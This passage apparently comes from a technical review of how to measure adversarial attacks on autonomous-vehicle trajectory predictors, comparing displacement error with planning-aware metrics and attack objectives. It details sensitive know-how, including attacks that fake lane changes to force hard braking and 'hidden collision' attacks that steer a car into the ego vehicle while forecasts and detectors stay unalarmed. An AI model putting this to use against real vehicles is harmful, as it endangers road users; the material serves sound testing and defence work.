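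AutoBot and AutoBot-Mini had the least steady forecasts, with values of 5.5 and 6.1, and by far the lowest scores with the single-future planner. The other learned predictors had values between 2.6 and 3.2. The kinematic predictor was the steadiest, at about 1, which may be why its large errors lowered its score so little. In one scene, the forecast kept jumping between two behaviours, and the planner replanned each time and drove jerkily. The contingency planner was less sensitive to unsteady forecasts.

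Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak correlation between consistency and driving with either of their planners. The planners may explain the difference, because RVO carries nothing over between steps and DESPOT already plans for many possible futures. The evidence from Bouzidi and colleagues also depends heavily on the two AutoBot models, whose predictions of the most likely path were unusually uncertain. Their low scores could come from that uncertainty or from inconsistency.

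ADE can be the same for a steady error and an alternating one. Suppose one attack moves every forecast 1 m towards the ego vehicle's lane, and another alternates between moving forecasts 1 m left and 1 m right. If the original forecasts are accurate, both attacks add the same error, but the steady shift could cause sustained braking, while the alternating one could make the car brake and release repeatedly. A tester can record how much each forecast changes from the last, but should allow for real corrections. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) checks which way two road users are predicted to pass each other, and counts the forecasts as consistent if the prediction switches once, but not if it then switches back.

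Some predictors also output an uncertainty estimate for each path, which ADE largely ignores. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that keeps further away from a road user when the forecast is less certain. With 8-second forecasts, a predictor called HAICU had a minADE of 5.7 m and a driving score of 0.79. Trajectron++ was more accurate, at 4.7 m, but scored only 0.55. Shah and colleagues then changed HAICU's uncertainty estimates without moving the centre of each path. Cutting the variance to a third gave a score of 0.77, and multiplying it by five gave 0.64. An attack that changed only the uncertainty estimates could therefore affect the driving.

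The constant-velocity rule did well in this experiment too, with the lowest error (3.9 m) and a score of 0.72. The simulator may be part of the reason. Shah and colleagues used nuPlan's reactive traffic, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that constant-velocity forecasts match those simulated cars more closely than learned forecasts do, at least over the next 0.1 seconds. Such traffic can make a learned predictor look less useful than it would be among human drivers.

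### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo reached a more favourable conclusion about open-loop measures. They trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing for training, minADE fell.

Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted models from this series to drive a simulated car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths for the car, chose one close to the rest with some preference for progress, and followed it for 0.1 seconds. A run lasted 30 seconds and failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as training compute grew. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a "good proxy" for closed-loop driving.

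The Waymo team offers an explanation for why its results conflict with earlier work, including that of Bouzidi and colleagues. Studies that compare different predictors also vary the architecture, training objective and model size, and any of these could hide a link between error and driving. The Waymo team varied only scale. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, accept this explanation and add that the relationship does not hold across architectures. Their evidence for that is weak. Across seven driving models, they found a rank correlation of −0.36 between the error of the model's own plan and its closed-loop score. Lower error tended to go with better driving, but seven models are too few to tell a moderate link from none.

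The distinction between one family and many doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Bouzidi and colleagues also compared models within a family and found no benefit from size. But the error of their small and large versions differed by only 1 to 11 cm during simulation, and they tested 50 scenes. The computing used to train the Waymo models varied more than a hundredfold, and a trend across that range can be too small to detect between two similar models.

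The studies also measured different things. Bouzidi and colleagues tested whether errors in predicting other road users mislead a separate planner. In the Waymo simulation, the model chose the ego vehicle's path directly, without a separate planner. Two of Waymo's three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress. Displacement error also measures departure from what people did, so it should agree with those failures to some extent. The results don't conflict, but the Waymo study provides little evidence about whether a wrong forecast of a neighbouring car leads to a bad plan.

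Waymo's scaling study doesn't show how many extra failures to expect when an attack raises ADE. Within the single model family it tested, error and failures fell together because more training improved both. An attack leaves the model and its training unchanged and corrupts the input for particular road users at particular moments.

### Average scenes and chosen scenes

Let $h(s,e)$ be the harm that forecast error $e$ causes in scene $s$, and let $e_M(s)$ be the error that predictor $M$ makes there. Studies of ordinary driving compare predictors by an average over scenes, while an attacker looks for the worst error within a permitted set $E(s)$:

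$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} h\big(s,e_M(s)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{e\in E(s)} h(s,e).$$

A predictor's average error can be low while its maximum error is very high. Suppose that in 10 scenes out of 1,000, an error of 3 m would cause a crash. Predictor A has an error of 1 m in every scene. Predictor B has an error of 0.5 m in 990 scenes and 3 m in those 10. B's average error is 0.525 m, little more than half of A's, but only B causes crashes. An attacker who can choose the scene and the direction of the error will look for those 10 scenes.

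In *Beelines*, Shridhar, Ma and colleagues (2020) found cases where forecast error did not match danger. They deliberately shortened a predictor's forecasts, simulated 99 difficult scenes, and ranked pedestrians and cyclists from largest to smallest forecast error at three seconds. A person who stepped into the street ranked only 120th, because the point where they stepped off was close to the forecast position on the pavement. A cyclist who rode away from the road ranked 3rd, despite having little chance of meeting the ego vehicle.

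Comparing different scenes can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) ran three learned predictors with one planner through 9,059 scenes. For each predictor, scenes with higher ADE tended to have better overall driving, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40. Speed is a likely reason, because on an open road cars travel faster, forecasts miss by more metres, and the ego vehicle makes good progress. The correlations don't show that adding 2 m of error to the forecasts in a given scene would improve the driving, or even be harmless.

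A weak correlation between ADE and driving quality in ordinary driving is a reason to doubt claims of danger based only on ADE, but it can't show that an attack is safe. To measure an attack's effect on driving, a tester has to compare driving with and without the altered input, using the same scene, predictor and planner.

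## Weighting prediction errors by their effect on the plan

Displacement error counts every road user and every direction equally, which is one reason it tracks driving quality poorly. A planning-aware metric gives more weight to errors that could change what the ego vehicle does. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, argue that such a metric should penalise dangerous errors more than harmless ones, work without any particular planner, require little computation and be easy to interpret. Working without a particular planner is the hardest requirement to meet, because whether an error is dangerous depends partly on the planner.

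### From planning cost to weight

Ivanovic and Pavone start with a cost function like the ones that planners minimise. It is a weighted sum

$$c=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s,u,\hat s),$$

where $s$ is the current state of all road users, $u$ is the ego vehicle's action and $\hat s$ holds the predicted positions of the others. Each feature $\phi_i$ measures something undesirable, such as drifting from the lane centre or coming close to a predicted position. To avoid relying on one planner, they fit the weights $\theta_i$ to recorded human driving, so that the paths people chose come out as locally the cheapest.

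The sensitivity of the cost to road user $a$ is the size of its gradient with respect to that road user's predicted positions, $g_a=|\nabla_{\hat s_a}c|$. It describes how fast the cost changes when the forecast shifts slightly. The closeness feature is a Gaussian bump. If its width is 1 m, its weight is 1, and $d$ is the distance between the predicted position and the ego vehicle's planned position at the same moment, then

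$$\phi(d)=e^{-d^2/2}, \qquad g=d\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

The sensitivities become weights, which multiply the ordinary errors:

$$\mathrm{piADE}=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}w_a\,\mathrm{ADE}_a, \qquad w_a=1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{b}g_b},$$

where $A$ is the number of road users. Replacing ADE with FDE gives piFDE. The same substitution for miss rate could produce a value above 100%, because the weights average more than 1. Dividing by the total weight avoids this:

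$$\text{weighted miss rate}=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\mathbf 1[\mathrm{minFDE}_a>2\text{ m}]}{\sum_a w_a}.$$

### Two cars with the same ADE

Suppose car A is driving alongside the ego vehicle, 3.7 m away in the next lane, but the forecast places it 1.5 m away. Car B is 30 m behind and driving away, and its forecast is also wrong by 2.2 m. If both errors stay constant over the forecast, ADE and FDE are 2.2 m for each car, and both forecasts count as misses.

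Car A's sensitivity is $1.5\,e^{-1.125}=0.49$, and car B's is practically zero. Their weights are therefore 2 and 1, and their weighted errors are 4.4 m and 2.2 m. The scene's ADE is 2.2 m, but its piADE is 3.3 m. The weighted miss rate would be 2/3 if the predictor had missed only car A and 1/3 if it had missed only car B. The ordinary miss rate would be 1/2 in both cases.

The result depends on how sensitivities are converted to weights. Ivanovic and Pavone also suggest a softmax, which replaces each $g$ in the fraction with $e^{g}$. This gives weights of 1.62 and 1.38, so car A counts only slightly more than car B. With either formula, the added weights sum to 1 across the scene, so no car's weight can exceed 2. An attack on one car in a crowded scene can therefore still have little effect on the weighted average, and a tester should report that car's weighted error separately.

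The exact weights may matter less than which road users receive any weight. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this in a small artificial world with no traffic, where a mask that only marked quantities as relevant or irrelevant performed identically to graded weights.

Ivanovic and Pavone tested their metric on a simulated head-on encounter with two forecasts that had the same ADE, 0.075 m. The forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that steered away had a sensitivity of 0.21. They used a different weight here, $1+\max(0,\,g_a-g_{\text{true}})$, where $g_{\text{true}}=0.57$ is the sensitivity at the other vehicle's true path. They report a 25% higher piADE for the first forecast, but this formula gives weights of 1.33 and 1, which would make it 33% higher.

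*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applied the method to nuScenes. Trajectron++'s most likely forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles with the greatest influence on the plan, which is reassuring for ordinary driving. The nearest road users often had little influence because many were pedestrians on the pavement, so distance alone would be a poor substitute for sensitivity.

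### What the gradient misses under attack

A gradient describes small changes, but an attack may move a forecast by metres. The table uses the same Gaussian bump as the example.

| Gap between forecast and ego vehicle | Cost | Sensitivity per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 m | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 1 m | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 m | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0 m | 1 | 0 |

Based on the sensitivity at 3.7 m, a shift of 2.2 m towards the ego vehicle would add about 0.009 to the cost. The shift actually adds 0.32, more than 35 times as much. A tester who used the unattacked forecast to decide which cars matter could therefore dismiss car A, even though the attack makes it matter.

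In the last row, the forecast puts a car exactly where the ego vehicle plans to be. The cost is at its highest there, but the sensitivity is zero because the cost curve is flat at its peak. The most direct false threat would therefore receive no extra weight.

Missed threats can also get too little weight. If a car is cutting in but the forecast keeps it in its lane, the sensitivity at the forecast is close to zero. The weight used in the head-on test has the same problem, since it rises only when the forecast is more sensitive than the truth. One remedy is to compute the sensitivity at both the true and the predicted path and use the larger value. Comparing the cost itself at the two paths is better, because it doesn't assume that the difference between them is small.

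The fitted cost function may also differ from the one used by the planner under test. In the nuScenes version, Ivanovic and Pavone obtained a weight of 11.9 for closeness to other road users' current positions and only 0.24 for closeness to their predicted positions. A planner that relies heavily on forecasts would have quite different sensitivities. The prediction term as written depends only on the road user with the smallest expected gap, so its gradient is zero for everyone else. An attack on the forecast for the second-nearest car would add no weight through this term until that car was predicted to be the nearest.

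Cao and colleagues scored their attack with both ordinary and planning-aware metrics. They note that altering one car's movement can also change the forecasts for other cars. A tester therefore has to weight the prediction errors for all road users in the scene, including those the attacker doesn't control.

### Comparing the plan with the one made from the truth

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the system's outputs and once with the truth, and measure how far apart the plans are. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for object detectors. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to output a probability for each place the car could be at each future moment. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

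$$\mathrm{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $o^*$ is the true set of objects, $o$ is the detected set, and $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the ego vehicle's position $\Delta$ seconds ahead. A perfect detector scores 0. Their network reads the last two seconds of detections and takes no forecasts, so testing a predictor this way requires a planner that does.

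Philion and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous, using scenes where PKL and the standard nuScenes detection score disagreed. The workers' choices matched PKL's 79% of the time, though some of their comments suggest they misunderstood the task. The scene with the worst PKL score contained a falsely detected vehicle directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the planner predict a stop.

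PKL measures how much a plan changes but not whether the change is harmful. Suppose a planner with true inputs gives driving on a 90% chance and braking 10%, and a false threat changes these to 20% and 80%. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)=1.15$. In the reverse case, the planner with true inputs gives braking a 90% chance, and a missed threat lowers this to 20%. The divergence is again 1.15, although the first error causes a needless stop and the second may cause a collision.

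PKL can even fall as the errors get worse. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) placed rings of false cars 3 m from the ego vehicle. PKL was 217 with ten cars and 179 with thirty, possibly because the planner stops searching for a path through dense traffic. They also found that PKL and ordinary precision ranked detectors similarly overall (rank correlation 0.93) but much less so among the best detectors (0.47), so the choice of metric matters most when comparing good systems.

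Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, point out that a wide detour around a false obstacle changes the plan a lot and costs little, while a slight swerve into a real one changes it little and costs a great deal. They measure the planner's preferences instead. Let $EU_p(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given the truth, $EU_q(a)$ the same given the system's outputs, and $a^*$ the best action given the truth. Their score is

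$$\min_a\Big(\big[EU_q(a^*)-EU_q(a)\big]-\big[EU_p(a^*)-EU_p(a)\big]\Big).$$

In one example, hitting a traffic cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has −5 and driving on safely has 0. The cone is beside the car's path, so driving on is better by 5. If the system wrongly places the cone in the path, braking seems better by 5. The error's score is −10 because the margin in favour of driving on falls from 5 to −5. An error with a score of −3 wouldn't change the plan, but it would cut that margin from 5 to 2. Such scores are useful in testing attacks because they show when a planner came close to a bad choice.

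This score can also identify the errors that determine whether a car can avoid a collision. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 m/s that needed about 30 m to stop. Their metric rated missing a stationary obstacle as most harmful when the obstacle was 30 m ahead, because the car would hit a closer one even after detecting it. PKL instead rated missing the closest obstacle as the worst error. A car with stronger brakes needed only about 20 m to stop, so the most harmful error depends on the vehicle as well as the planner.

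Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes on which metrics disagreed and preferred this score to PKL 61% of the time. However, computing the score requires access to the planner's utilities, and Li and Yang warn that scores from different planners aren't comparable.

### Replacing one forecast at a time

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, weight errors while training the predictor. They give the planner the true future of everyone in the scene and record its control output $u$. They then replace the true path of road user $n$ with a path sampled from the predictor, run the planner again and record $\hat u_n^k$. Repeating this for $K$ samples gives the weight

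$$w_n=\max_{k\le K}\lVert u-\hat u_n^k\rVert_1,$$

and training maximises $\sum_n w_n\log q(y_n\mid x)$, where $q(y_n\mid x)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the true path $y_n$ after observing the past movements $x$. The predictor thus learns most from the road users whose forecasts could change the controls.

The test used CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road where pedestrians sometimes stepped out. In 100 runs, a predictor with ordinary training led to 11 collisions and the control-aware version led to one. The control-aware version's ADE was slightly worse, at 2.14 m against 2.09 m. The drop in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the car also drove about 5% slower.

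McAllister and colleagues recorded four collisions when they weighted errors by the planner's gradient at the predicted path, and nine when they used the gradient at the true path. In 100 runs, four collisions isn't reliably different from one, but they also warn that a local gradient can mislead if it changes sharply across the possible forecasts. Training the predictor only to reproduce the right controls, with no term for the true path, gave 14 collisions and an ADE of 3.48 m, so displacement error is still useful, even if it is a poor measure of harm on its own.

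The replacement step can also test an attack if the tester replaces only the attacked car's forecast with its true future and compares the planner's outputs. In the fake lane change described earlier, the difference would be up to 12 m/s² of braking. For an error along a neighbouring lane that leaves the plan unchanged, the difference would be zero, however large the ADE. This method avoids the problem with small changes because it compares whole forecasts.

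The planner is worth running because even a predicted conflict doesn't always change the plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes edits to the internal predictions of three driving models. Some edits made a neighbour's path overlap the ego vehicle's, and others corrected a wrong prediction. The ego plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases, or roughly six in ten.

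Changing one road user at a time can hide effects when two of them force the same response. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two objects that each make the ego vehicle stop. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The paper proposes starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. For an attack that alters several forecasts, a tester should also replace all the altered forecasts together.

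### Detecting harmful errors while driving

Planning cost can also serve as an alarm. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, sample $M$ futures from the predictor and compute the planning cost of each. When the predicted moment arrives, they compute the cost $c^\star$ of what actually happened. Sorting the predicted costs from lowest to highest, the detector raises an alarm if

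$$c^\star\ge \hat c^{\,(M-n)},$$

where $n$ sets how strict the test is. With $n=0$, the observed cost must reach the highest predicted one.

They define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top fraction $p$ of the predicted distribution, and they prove that the false alarm rate is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}.$$

With $p=0.05$, $M=59$ and $n=0$, the bound on false alarms is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. But this bound and the one on missed anomalies add up to 1, so the same settings guarantee only that the detector misses no more than 95.2% of anomalies. Its measured performance was much better than that.

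Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan by hand and judged 3.5% harmful. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a harmful forecast above a harmless one. Their detector scored 0.946, compared with 0.864 for time to collision and 0.693 for a test of how unlikely the actual movement was according to the forecast. At its best setting, their detector missed 7.9% of harmful forecasts and raised false alarms on 8.4% of harmless ones. Because harmful forecasts were rare, those rates imply about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones.

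During an attack, the detector can catch threats that the forecast misses, but not false threats. If a car cuts in when the forecast said it wouldn't, the observed cost is higher than predicted. If the forecast includes a cut-in that never happens, the observed cost is lower than predicted, and the detector is designed to ignore the error. It would therefore probably miss the fake lane change that required the hardest braking in Zhang and colleagues' work. It also responds only after the unexpected cost appears, which may leave little time to brake.

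### Adding the spread of predictions

Da and colleagues propose a metric, ED-Eva, that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide range of predicted futures in dangerous ones. A neural network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and the score is

$$P_c\cdot\mathrm{GAD}-(1-P_c)\cdot\mathrm{ADE}, \qquad \mathrm{GAD}=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\det\Sigma_t^{(n)}}.$$

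Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $T$ is the number of time steps. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far the predicted positions spread, so GAD is proportional to the area they cover.

Across the 9,059 scenes, ED-Eva's correlation with overall driving quality was 0.22, 0.27 and 0.18 for the three learned predictors. Of the metrics tested, including ADE, only ED-Eva had a correlation with the expected sign for all three, but it accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality. GAD alone had correlations of −0.59, 0.61 and −0.59, so a wider spread doesn't reliably go with better driving. Much of the improvement may come from the network's assessment of the scene.

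The score is unsuitable for measuring an attack because it can improve as the forecasts get worse. For example, if $P_c$ is 0.91, GAD is 0.5 and ADE is 1 m, the score is 0.37. If an attack scatters the predicted paths so that GAD and ADE both rise to 4, the score rises to 3.28. GAD is calculated without comparing the paths with the truth, so a random range of futures can raise it as much as a useful one. The attack could also change $P_c$, since the network's input includes the recent movements that the attacker alters.

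### Which metric to use

| Question | Metric | Main problem under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecast errors deserve attention when no planner is available? | Weighted ADE, FDE or miss rate (Ivanovic and Pavone) | Unreliable for large shifts and missed threats |
| How much did the plan change? | PKL (Philion and colleagues) | Can score a needless stop and a missed one equally |
| How close did the planner come to a different choice? | Change in preference (Li and Yang) | Needs the planner's utilities |
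| Did the attacked car's forecast change the controls? | Replacing its forecast (McAllister and colleagues) | Can miss effects that involve several cars |
| Would a monitor catch the error on the road? | Cost-based detector (Farid and colleagues) | Ignores false threats |
| Which predictor balances accuracy and variety in ordinary driving? | ED-Eva (Da and colleagues) | Can reward scattered forecasts |

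Replacing the forecast is the most direct of these checks on whether an attack affects driving, provided the tester uses the actual planner and reports whether the car brakes more or less. If a paper publishes only forecasts, weighted errors can help identify the scenes worth running with a planner.

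## Choosing what a test attack should maximise

A test attack searches a set of permitted changes to a neighbouring car's path for the one that maximises a chosen quantity, called the attack objective. The objective determines which errors the test can find. If it is prediction error alone, the search may select a change that makes the predictor forecast the car veering off the far side of the road. The tester then knows that the predictor can be badly wrong, but not whether a smaller error in another direction would make the ego vehicle brake.

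Objectives aimed at the predictor come in five main kinds. In the table, $s_t$ is the other car's true position at future step $t$, $p_t$ is its predicted position under attack, and $p^0_t$ is its predicted position without the attack. $e_t$ is the ego vehicle's planned position. The tester picks the direction $n_t$ (a unit vector), the target path $y_t$ and the weights $w_t$. In the last row, $a_t$ is the path the attacking car then drives.

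| Objective | Formula | Error it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | maximise $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert p_t-s_t\rVert$ | Any large error |
| Direction | maximise $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t-s_t)\cdot n_t$ | A false lane change or change of speed |
| Target path | minimise $\sum_t w_t\lVert p_t-y_t\rVert$ | One specific false manoeuvre |
| False collision | minimise $\min_t\lVert p_t-e_t\rVert$ | A false threat |
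| Hidden collision | minimise $\min_t\lVert a_t-e_t\rVert+\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert p_t-p^0_t\rVert$ | A missed threat |

Only the last two formulas contain the ego vehicle's position. A direction or target-path attack can still produce a threat, but the tester has to choose the direction or the path with the ego vehicle in mind.

### Three wrong forecasts with the same ADE

Suppose a forecast of another car's position is wrong by 1 m after one second, 2 m after two seconds and 3 m after three seconds. The average displacement error (ADE) is 2 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 3 m, regardless of the direction of the errors.

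In the first case, the other car is alongside in the next lane, 3.7 m away, and holds its lane at the same speed as the ego vehicle. If the forecast wrongly shows it drifting away from the ego vehicle, the plan doesn't change. The error would matter only if the ego vehicle were planning to move into that lane, because the forecast would overstate the space there.

If the same car appears to drift towards the ego vehicle instead, its predicted centre ends 0.7 m from where the ego vehicle plans to be. Both cars are 1.7 m wide, so they are predicted to touch after two seconds, 30 m ahead. A planner that stops the ego vehicle before that point must brake at 3.75 m/s², while one that only drops 5 m behind its planned position by then must brake at 2.5 m/s².

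For the third forecast, the other car is 40 m ahead in the ego lane, moving at 1 m/s at the end of a queue. The forecast is that it will stop where it is. The ego vehicle already had to brake at 2.45 m/s² to match the car's speed, and the forecast raises this to 2.8 m/s².

| Forecast | ADE | Average shift towards the ego lane | Closest predicted distance between centres | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
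| Away from the ego lane | 2 m | −2 m | 4.7 m | None |
| Into the ego lane | 2 m | +2 m | 0.7 m | 2.5 to 3.75 m/s² |
| Stops short ahead | 2 m | 0 m | About 10 m | 2.8 m/s², up from 2.45 |

A displacement objective scores all three forecasts equally. A false-collision objective, or a direction objective pointed at the ego lane, would pick the second.

### Displacement from the true path

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) compared several objectives on the same 1,024 scenes. In each scene, one of 16 people driving in a simulator had turned left across the path of an oncoming car, which served as the ego vehicle. Trajectron++ generated 100 possible paths for the turning car in each scene, and the researchers counted a path as a predicted collision if it overlapped the ego vehicle's recorded path.

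Maximising displacement raised ADE from 0.115 m to 4.045 m, but the predicted collision rate fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. The false-collision objective raised ADE to only 1.37 m but produced a predicted collision rate of 2.0%. A tester who ranked the two attacks by ADE would have picked the one that produced fewer predicted collisions.

The paths behind the 4 m error needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times gravity, so no car could have driven them. When the researchers altered the car's acceleration and steering within realistic limits, the displacement attack reached an ADE of 1.03 m. When they also required the car's later path to stay close to the original turn, ADE fell to 0.25 m, eliminating about 85% of the error the realistic attack had added.

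Predicted collisions rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the same time. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues suggest that a large error in this scene can make the predicted turn so wide that it misses the oncoming car, while a smaller error leaves the predicted path in the car's way.

*DTP-Attack* shows a similar side effect. The version designed to raise prediction error multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2, depending on the predictor and dataset. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, the share of forecasts that left the road rose from 2.2% to 28.1%. When a car is wrongly predicted to leave the road on the side away from the ego vehicle, ADE rises but the predicted path doesn't block the ego vehicle.

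Displacement is more useful for comparing predictors or defences. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked two predictors on recordings of German roundabouts, with an attack limit of 0.25 m. Trajectron++ was the more accurate predictor in ordinary traffic, but under attack its ADE rose from 0.116 m to 4.989 m, while ADAPT's rose only from 0.537 m to 0.655 m.

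The tested defence runs the predictor on 20 randomly disturbed copies of the car's history and averages the forecasts. In its best form, which also adds noise during training, it cut Trajectron++'s error under attack to 0.487 m but raised its error without an attack to 0.376 m. The experiment didn't include a planner, so it can't show whether the defence would make a car drive better.

### Deviation in a chosen direction

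A direction objective keeps the sign of the error, which ADE discards. The fake lane change described earlier came from a direction objective.

*DTP-Attack* treats changing the predicted intention as a separate goal from increasing the prediction error. It counts the intention as changed when the forecast shifts by an average of more than 2 m to one side, or more than 3 m forwards or backwards. The altered path must also pass a check that a vehicle could drive it. The paper tests 100 scenes per dataset and allows 1,000 queries to the predictor per scene. The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against GRIP++ and the version of Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41% against the version with a map.

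The attack looks for the smallest change to the car's path that pushes the deviation past a 2 m threshold, rather than for the largest possible deviation. The reported sideways shifts of 2.01 to 2.33 m therefore mostly reflect the choice of threshold. The size of the path change is more informative, and the paper puts it at under 0.45 m. A tester can use the same approach with a threshold taken from the planner, such as the shift at which it starts to brake hard.

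The success rates lack a baseline, which would be the share of forecasts that pass the threshold without an attack. The paper does give the average sideways deviation without an attack, between 0.01 and 0.3 m, but leftward and rightward errors cancel in a signed average. GRIP++ has an ADE of 4.34 m on nuScenes even without an attack, so some of its forecasts may already pass a threshold. Interpreting the 81% success rate for that combination requires knowing how many do.

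Left and right are also relative to the attacked car, so a leftward shift creates a false threat only if the ego vehicle is on that side. The paper combines all four directions into one success rate. It says a false left turn would trigger emergency braking, but the researchers didn't run a planner.

### Closeness to a path the tester specifies

Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, argue that an attack that only maximises prediction error may shift the forecast into a lane where it endangers nobody. Their attack instead starts with a complete false path and tries to make the predictor forecast it. In their illustration, a car makes another driver's predictor forecast that the car will speed up and squeeze between two vehicles.

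The attacks targeted GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape. The attacker knew the predictors' parameters and could shift positions by at most 1 m, with further limits on speed and acceleration. The target paths were on average 0.94 to 2.70 m from the true ones. Under attack, the forecasts landed 0.03 to 0.28 m from the targets.

Those distances are weighted averages that count later positions more heavily. With weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, misses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 m give a score of 0.25 m, compared with a plain average of 0.33 m. That weighting suits a tester who cares where the car ends up. A planner may react when the predicted path first enters the ego lane, so a test of braking should also give weight to that moment.

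Comparing an attack with random noise helps to show whether the attack controls the forecast or the model is just sensitive to small changes in its input. Noise can make a forecast worse, but it is very unlikely to produce one particular manoeuvre. Tan and colleagues moved each past position at random by up to 2% of the usual distance between positions. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, this raised the ordinary error from 0.013 m to 0.413 m, but the forecasts stayed 2.26 m from the target path, compared with 0.14 m under attack.

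The ordinary error of 0.013 m is hard to believe for three seconds of city traffic, and *DTP-Attack* reports 1.66 m for the same predictor and dataset. The contrast between attack and noise is still large enough to be informative, but the exact distances need confirmation.

Tan and colleagues didn't run a planner, so their results don't show how many of their target paths would have changed a planner's decisions. A tester can instead start with the planner, giving it a range of false predicted paths and recording which ones cause hard braking or an unsafe merge. Those paths then become the attack's targets. If the attack can't make the predictor output any of them within realistic limits, that is some evidence that the predictor resists attacks that would cause dangerous driving. Tan and colleagues, for example, couldn't reach a target path much faster than the car's actual motion without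 relaxing their constraints. But a failed attack doesn't prove that every harmful path is out of reach, because the search may have missed a way to produce one.

### Closeness of the prediction to the ego plan

A false-collision objective pulls the forecast towards wherever the ego vehicle plans to be at the same moment, so the tester doesn't have to pick a path by hand. The times must match because two cars can pass through the same point several seconds apart without a conflict. The roadside-object attack mentioned earlier also used distance to the ego vehicle's plan.

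In the left-turn scenes, this objective had little effect once the altered paths were realistic. It raised predicted collisions from 1.5% to about 2%, no more than the displacement attack did when the car had to keep to its turn. The forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds, which gives a predicted path little time to bend towards the ego vehicle, so the weak result may be due more to the scene than to the objective.

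Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, found a larger effect with a different attack, on cars that share sensor data by radio. The attacker's car sends false data that shifts the victim's perceived position of a third car by at most 0.5 m in each frame. A "move-in" attack brings the third car's predicted path close to the victim's planned path, creating a false threat. A "move-out" attack shifts the predicted path away while the third car is actually approaching, so the victim misses a real threat.

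In recorded and simulated driving data, between 25% and 50% of cases brought the predicted path into a danger zone the researchers defined around the victim. They then ran a driving system in the CARLA simulator, where move-in attacks caused unwarranted braking in 75% of scenarios and move-out attacks increased collision risk in 40%. The 40% figure counts increases in risk, not collisions. Because the CARLA scenes differ from those in the driving data, the results don't show what share of predicted conflicts leads to braking. They still make this objective a good first choice for a tester looking for needless braking.

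### A real collision course that looks safe

The objectives above change the forecast but not the path the attacking car actually takes afterwards. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues also introduced an objective that covers both, in which the attacking car hits the ego vehicle while the forecast stays close to what it would have been without the attack. They argue that this is more dangerous than a false threat, which only makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily.

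With realistic acceleration and steering, 72% of the altered paths ran into the ego vehicle's recorded path. The largest shift in the car's past positions averaged 7 cm. ADE stayed at about 0.12 m, almost the same as without an attack, so a tester screening attacks by ADE would discard this one.

ADE stays low partly because the researchers' formula compares the forecast with the original recorded turn rather than the colliding path that the attacking car takes. The error against the colliding path would be larger, and anyone using this objective should report it as well.

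The 72% isn't a crash rate, because the ego vehicle in these scenes drives straight at constant speed and no planner could respond. Each scene also contains only one forecast, made 1.2 seconds before the possible collision. Braking at 8 m/s² for 1.2 seconds leaves a car almost 6 m behind where it would otherwise have been, so a planner that received a corrected forecast in the first few tenths of a second might avoid some of these collisions.

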